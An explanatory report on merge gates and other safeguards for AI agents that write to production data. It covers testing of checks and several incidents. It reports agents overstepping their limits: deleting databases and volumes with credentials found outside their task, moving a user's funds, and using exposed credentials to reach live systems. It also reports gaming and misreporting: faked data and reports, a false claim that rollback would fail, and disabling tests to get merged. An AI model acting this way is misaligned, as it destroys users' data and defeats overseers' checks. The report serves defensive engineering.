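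All three benchmarks score the agents, and none measures how well a gate stops their mistakes. To measure that, researchers could let agents attempt the benchmark tasks and use the known answers to label each result as sound or harmful. They could then run only the checks a company could have written without knowing the answers. This would give a catch rate for mistakes agents actually make. The tasks from *Skill Issues* are especially suitable because they already run on a platform with branches.

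Bauplan's papers, lakeFS's announcement and the data-quality studies include no independent count of harmful agent writes stopped by a merge gate in use, and no false alarm rate for such a gate. Bauplan should have some of the raw data, since Schneider and colleagues report that merges made up 43% of branch operations in a sample of its production logs from May 2026.

Counting refused merges is not enough to measure how well the checks catch harmful changes. In the example of 1,000 merges, a company could claim to have blocked 65 harmful changes, although 49 of the 65 were sound, and it would not know about the 4 harmful changes that got through. For a credible figure, someone with no stake in the result would have to examine a sample of both refused and accepted merges.

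### Testing a check before it may block merges

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company that makes software for connecting other programs, has had to decide which checks on code deserve the power to stop a merge. Cazalet, in *How MuleSoft Is Raising the Trust Bar for AI-Generated Code*, describes a system of AI checks called Golden Gate. A new check goes through several stages:

1. The team tests it on code with known vulnerabilities, on clean code and on pull requests that have already merged.
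2. It runs the check at least three times on the same pull requests and counts only findings that appear in a majority of the runs.
3. The check starts in advisory mode, in which developers see its findings but can merge anyway.
4. The team lets it block merges only if at least 95% of its repeatable findings are correct. The tests must cover at least five repositories, and someone must independently audit a sample of the findings.

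One check was meant to flag changes with system-wide risks, but it repeatedly flagged routine maintenance. Its precision was 45% over 75 pull requests, so the team never released it. Another check looks for changes that quietly switch off tests or other safeguards, which an agent might do to get its work merged. In 30 days, it produced 369 findings on more than 2,200 pull requests, and developers rejected 3 as inaccurate. Developers can also override a check that malfunctions.

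The company's own account gives figures for precision but no catch rate, although the code with known vulnerabilities could provide one. The number of rejections probably understates the false alarms, because a developer can ignore a wrong finding without formally rejecting it. Requiring a finding to recur across repeated checks can also mean missing real problems. If a model notices a real problem in 40% of its runs, the problem has only about a 35% chance of appearing in at least two runs out of three.

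A 95% precision bar is very strict when harmful changes are rare. In the example of 1,000 merges, checks with the same catch rate would meet it only if they wrongly stopped none of the 980 sound merges. For a table such as orders, the shop might reasonably accept much lower precision, because thousands of wrong refunds would be far worse than the time spent investigating refusals. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to look into each refusal, the 65 refusals take about 22 hours, or roughly 80 minutes for each harmful merge stopped.

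Engineers can fairly easily test a new data check on past merges. As long as the files still exist, an engineer can open a branch from the commit before a merge, repeat the merge there and run the check. Most merges that nobody has had to correct are probably sound, so the share of them that the check refuses is an estimate of its false alarm rate.

To measure the catch rate, the engineer can plant errors on test branches by dividing correct amounts by 100, deleting a day's orders or entering some orders twice. Someone other than the check's author should choose the errors, because the author may choose mostly mistakes that the check was written to find.

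The shop can then run the check in advisory mode, where it records its results but doesn't block merges. In lakeFS, a webhook can do this by always returning a success code. After a month, the engineer compares the results with the errors that people have found in production. If the check is good enough, the engineer sets it to block merges by returning a failure code when it finds a problem. The shop should repeat the test with planted errors whenever it changes the tables or gives the agent a new model, because either change can introduce mistakes that the check hasn't been tested on.

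## Incidents in which agents damaged data, and what a gate would have done

The case for merge gates first assumes that every write goes through the gate. Even a thoroughly tested check does nothing if an agent can change production without triggering it. The best-known incidents of the past two years show how agents reach data by other routes.

The published accounts of these incidents mention no merge gate, so what one would have done must be inferred from the reported facts. The comparison below assumes an ordinary gate, where the agent's database login reaches only a branch and checks on row counts and table structure run before the merge. It also assumes that the gate does not remove any other passwords and keys the agent could find.

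### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its production database on a storage volume, which works like a disk, at the hosting provider Railway. PocketOS lost that volume on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

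The fullest account is by the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He says the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when the following happened:

1. The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
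2. It looked for a key that would let it do so and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway accepted the token and carried out the request without asking for confirmation.

This took nine seconds. The volume also contained Railway's backups of the database, and the newest remaining backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

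When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent produced this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is clearer that written instructions did not prevent the deletion, since Crane says the project had explicit safety rules.

Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Techzine writes that the company could not fully recover data from the past few months. Crane's account gives the same impression, but he wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet tell him whether recovery was possible. On April 27, he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was recovered, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*,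 Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back up "with all their data".

PocketOS's founder and its provider, Railway, agree that Railway recovered the data, but only Railway says that nothing is missing. By the time of the recovery, PocketOS's customers had been working from the old backup for about two days. Somebody presumably had to combine their new entries with the recovered database, but neither account describes this.

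Crane and Railway also disagree about the token, which was meant for web domains but could delete a production database. Crane writes that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but concedes that its token creation process didn't make that option obvious.

### Deletions that would have bypassed the gate

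A merge gate would not have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent's request deleted the storage volume underneath the database and involved no merge for the gate to check. If PocketOS had run Dolt on that volume, the same request would have removed every branch, including main, and the whole commit history.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the learning community DataTalks.Club, lost a database in a similar way in February 2026. He was using Claude Code to set up a second website on Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. He explains in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he wanted the new site to share part of the existing infrastructure to save money. Claude had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and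 snapshots*.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on Grigorev's new laptop, which led the automation to erase the live system instead of cleaning up duplicates. According to *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev's post-mortem on his newsletter alexeyondata, a Terraform command with automatic approval removed the production infrastructure, including the database and its backups, at about 11 p.m. on February 26. Amazon's support staff found a surviving copy on their side about an hour and a half later and had restored the database, which included a table of 1,943,200 rows, by 10 p.m. the next day.

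Terraform has its own gate. Before it changes anything, it normally lists what it will create and destroy, then waits for approval unless automatic approval is on. A gate for table changes would not have helped Grigorev, but a rule that somebody else must approve Terraform's list might have, because the list would have included the database.

### Deletions that a gate would have stopped

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose software builds applications from plain-language instructions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he later posted that it did (LatestLY).

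Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He promised a post-mortem, according to NDTV, and said Replit was starting to separate development and production databases automatically. The Stack considers the affair overblown, partly because Replit had backups and users could restore a project with one click.

A merge gate would probably have stopped this deletion, because a row-count check would have blocked the merge of the emptied tables. Replit's remedy isolates production, as a branch would, but doesn't by itself check the changes that later move from development to production.

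A less direct deletion became public in July 2026. The only source for what happened is a developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*. While reworking some pages of a personal website, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database and let it run commands and fix problems with the tables' structure and content.

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure. One of its commands compares two versions of the structure using a "shadow" database, which Prisma empties first. The agent gave the production database's address as the shadow, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, deleting users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were missing afterwards because Prisma rebuilt the structure from outdated files that didn't include them. The developer recovered part of the data from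 backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and refill its database.

Prisma says that since version 6.15 its software has refused to run the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. Antipov doesn't say which version the developer used, and a command for comparing structures may not count as destructive. A merge gate checks the result, so it doesn't need to recognise the command, and 22 emptied tables would fail a row count. But the gate only protects the data if the agent doesn't have the address and password of the production database. If these were in the project's settings file, the agent could make the same mistake without a merge.

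### Changes that might have passed

Lemkin also complained, according to NDTV, that Replit's agent kept covering up bugs by creating fake data and fake reports. Fake data is harder for a gate to catch than an empty table. Like the shop's $12.50 order, 1,190 invented companies could pass every check that doesn't compare them with an independent source, in this case a business register.

It is unclear whether an agent was involved in the loss of a Swedish television season. In October 2026, the channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire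 edit weeks before release* reports that, after an investigation, TV4 blamed "the human factor" and not AI. The raw footage survived, but the backup of the edit had failed.

If Aftonbladet's sources are right, the agent had direct access to the files, so a gate elsewhere would not have helped. A system such as lakeFS, which can version any kind of file, could have confined the deletion to a branch.

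| Case | Loss or change | Recovery | Likely result with a merge gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Storage volume with the database and its backups | Complete, according to Railway | Bypassed |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | Production infrastructure, including the database and its backups | Amazon restored the database within a day | Bypassed |
| Replit, July 2025 | Live database | Rollback worked | Stopped |
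| Replit, July 2025 | Fake data | Not reported | Might have passed |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Contents of 22 tables | Partial | Stopped if the agent could reach only a branch |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Finished edit of a season | Raw footage only | Unclear, since TV4 denies that AI caused the loss |

At PocketOS and in Grigorev's case, the command that bypassed the tables also removed the backups, probably because a key that can delete storage can often also delete the backups stored with it.

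### How common such incidents are

A handful of widely reported cases can't show how often agents damage data. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) tried to count incidents for the security company Cyera, starting with 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

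*The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (Cyera, 2026) opens with what appears to be the Replit incident. Cyera has a commercial interest in this problem, as the series accompanies the launch of a product called Agent Guardian.

The count also has weaknesses. The three main categories add up to 218 cases, not 188, perhaps because some cases are in more than one. Three incidents listed as separate each involved a bill of $47,000, so one story may have been counted several times. The report also says PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had announced a full recovery a month earlier. The 188 cases show that such harm occurs, but we can't calculate a precise rate from them.

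The largest category, "real-world damage", has 137 cases. In 65 of these, an agent deleted data, code or cloud resources. Another 23 were silent failures, such as invented records or faked test results. A gate with good checks would be most useful against silent failures, because people usually notice a missing database even without a gate.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 205 of them from GitHub. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, and an agent then labelled all 290. In the 207 reports that involved actual damage or a working exploit, about 42% of the damage was outside the project the agent was working on, and 40% could not be fully undone, according to YoloFS's *Study breakdown*. The study concerns files rather than production tables, and the researchers propose their own filesystem as the remedy. Still, the 42%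 figure gives companies reason to doubt that an agent will stay within its task.

Users noticed the problem immediately in 83% of these cases. That figure probably reflects how incidents are reported as much as how agents behave, because people can report only the errors they find. Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of obvious deletions, which often bypass a gate, and understate the share of subtle errors that could pass a gate's checks.

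### Safeguards beside the gate

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post for Prisma, argues that these disasters are failures of tools, not agents. Madden is promoting a tool, but the cases partly support his claim. Four safeguards would have prevented or limited much of the damage, even if the agents had been no more reliable.

An agent's key should allow only what its task requires, and the agent should not be able to read anyone else's keys. The branch-scoped credentials that lakeFS advertises don't help if the agent runs on an engineer's laptop that also holds a key to the storage. The shop could run its agent in a container that holds only the agent's own credentials. To test this setup, an engineer could search the container for other keys and try to delete a test volume with the agent's credentials.

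PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the token worked in both. If the shop puts staging and production in different accounts at its provider, a staging token fails in production even when the agent confuses the two. Separate accounts cost more than a shared one, which is why Grigorev combined his two projects.

**Backups the agent cannot reach.** PocketOS and Grigorev both recovered their data from copies held by their providers, which neither had planned to rely on. Crane waited three days for news of the recovery, and Grigorev upgraded his support contract at midnight to get a faster answer. Grigorev has since added backups in separate storage and turned on deletion protection. The shop should keep a copy in an account its agents have no credentials for. It should also practise restoring that copy regularly, since Mastiff's backup apparently failed when the company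 needed it. With nightly copies, the shop could still lose up to a day of orders, or 4,000.

Even an ordinary file-sharing service can provide such a copy. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the law professor William Baude lost a year of lecture notes after asking Claude to update page numbers. He recovered them from Dropbox.

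**Delayed deletion.** When a user deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours. The agent's request used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. Abdelwahab says Railway now applies the delay to that route and to the backups. A delay has to cover every route, and the agent must not have permission to shorten it.

The length of the delay also matters. PocketOS lost its volume on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon. That is long enough for a business that serves customers on Saturday, but not for an office that discovers the loss on Monday. The delay does not help with the shop's 12,000 wrong amounts, because the agent overwrote values and deleted nothing.

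Crane wants providers to add a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for example by text message. This would suit the deletion of a production volume, which is rare and easy to describe. If the provider also sent a message for every routine change, people would probably start approving the changes without reading the messages.

### Harms that no merge gate covers

A merge gate controls what enters production tables, but an agent can do harm without writing to those tables. Halamish and Tokarev describe a user who asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. According to the user's report on GitHub, the agent also moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, from one of his wallets to another. He still owned the money, but an agent with the same access could have sent it to a stranger.

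Messages are just as hard to take back. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* reports that in July 2026, during test tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete, false visa applications with the US State Department. Both outlets cite a report by Anthropic.

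A company can bring some of these actions under the gate by turning them into data. Instead of sending an e-mail or issuing a refund, the shop's agent would add a row to a table of outgoing messages or payments on its branch. A separate program would send the messages and payments after the merge. Before the merge, the finance team could see that a refund of $12.50 was about to go to someone who had paid $1,250. This works only if the agent has no e-mail tool or payment password of its own, and customers have to wait for the review.

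A merge gate doesn't prevent harm from reading data, because the harm can occur as soon as the agent sees a record or passes it on. On October 15, 2026, India's computer emergency response team, Cert-In, warned that AI models in research and evaluation had gone beyond their tasks and accessed live systems. They used exposed credentials to reach business records, including personal data. None of the affected organisations had noticed, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. The AI developers found the intrusions in their own reviews.

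Data branches can increase this risk, because a new branch starts with all the data on main. The shop's agent needs order numbers and amounts to correct the orders, but its branch may also give it customers' names and addresses. Before opening the branch, the shop should restrict which tables and columns the agent can read and block the agent's internet access.
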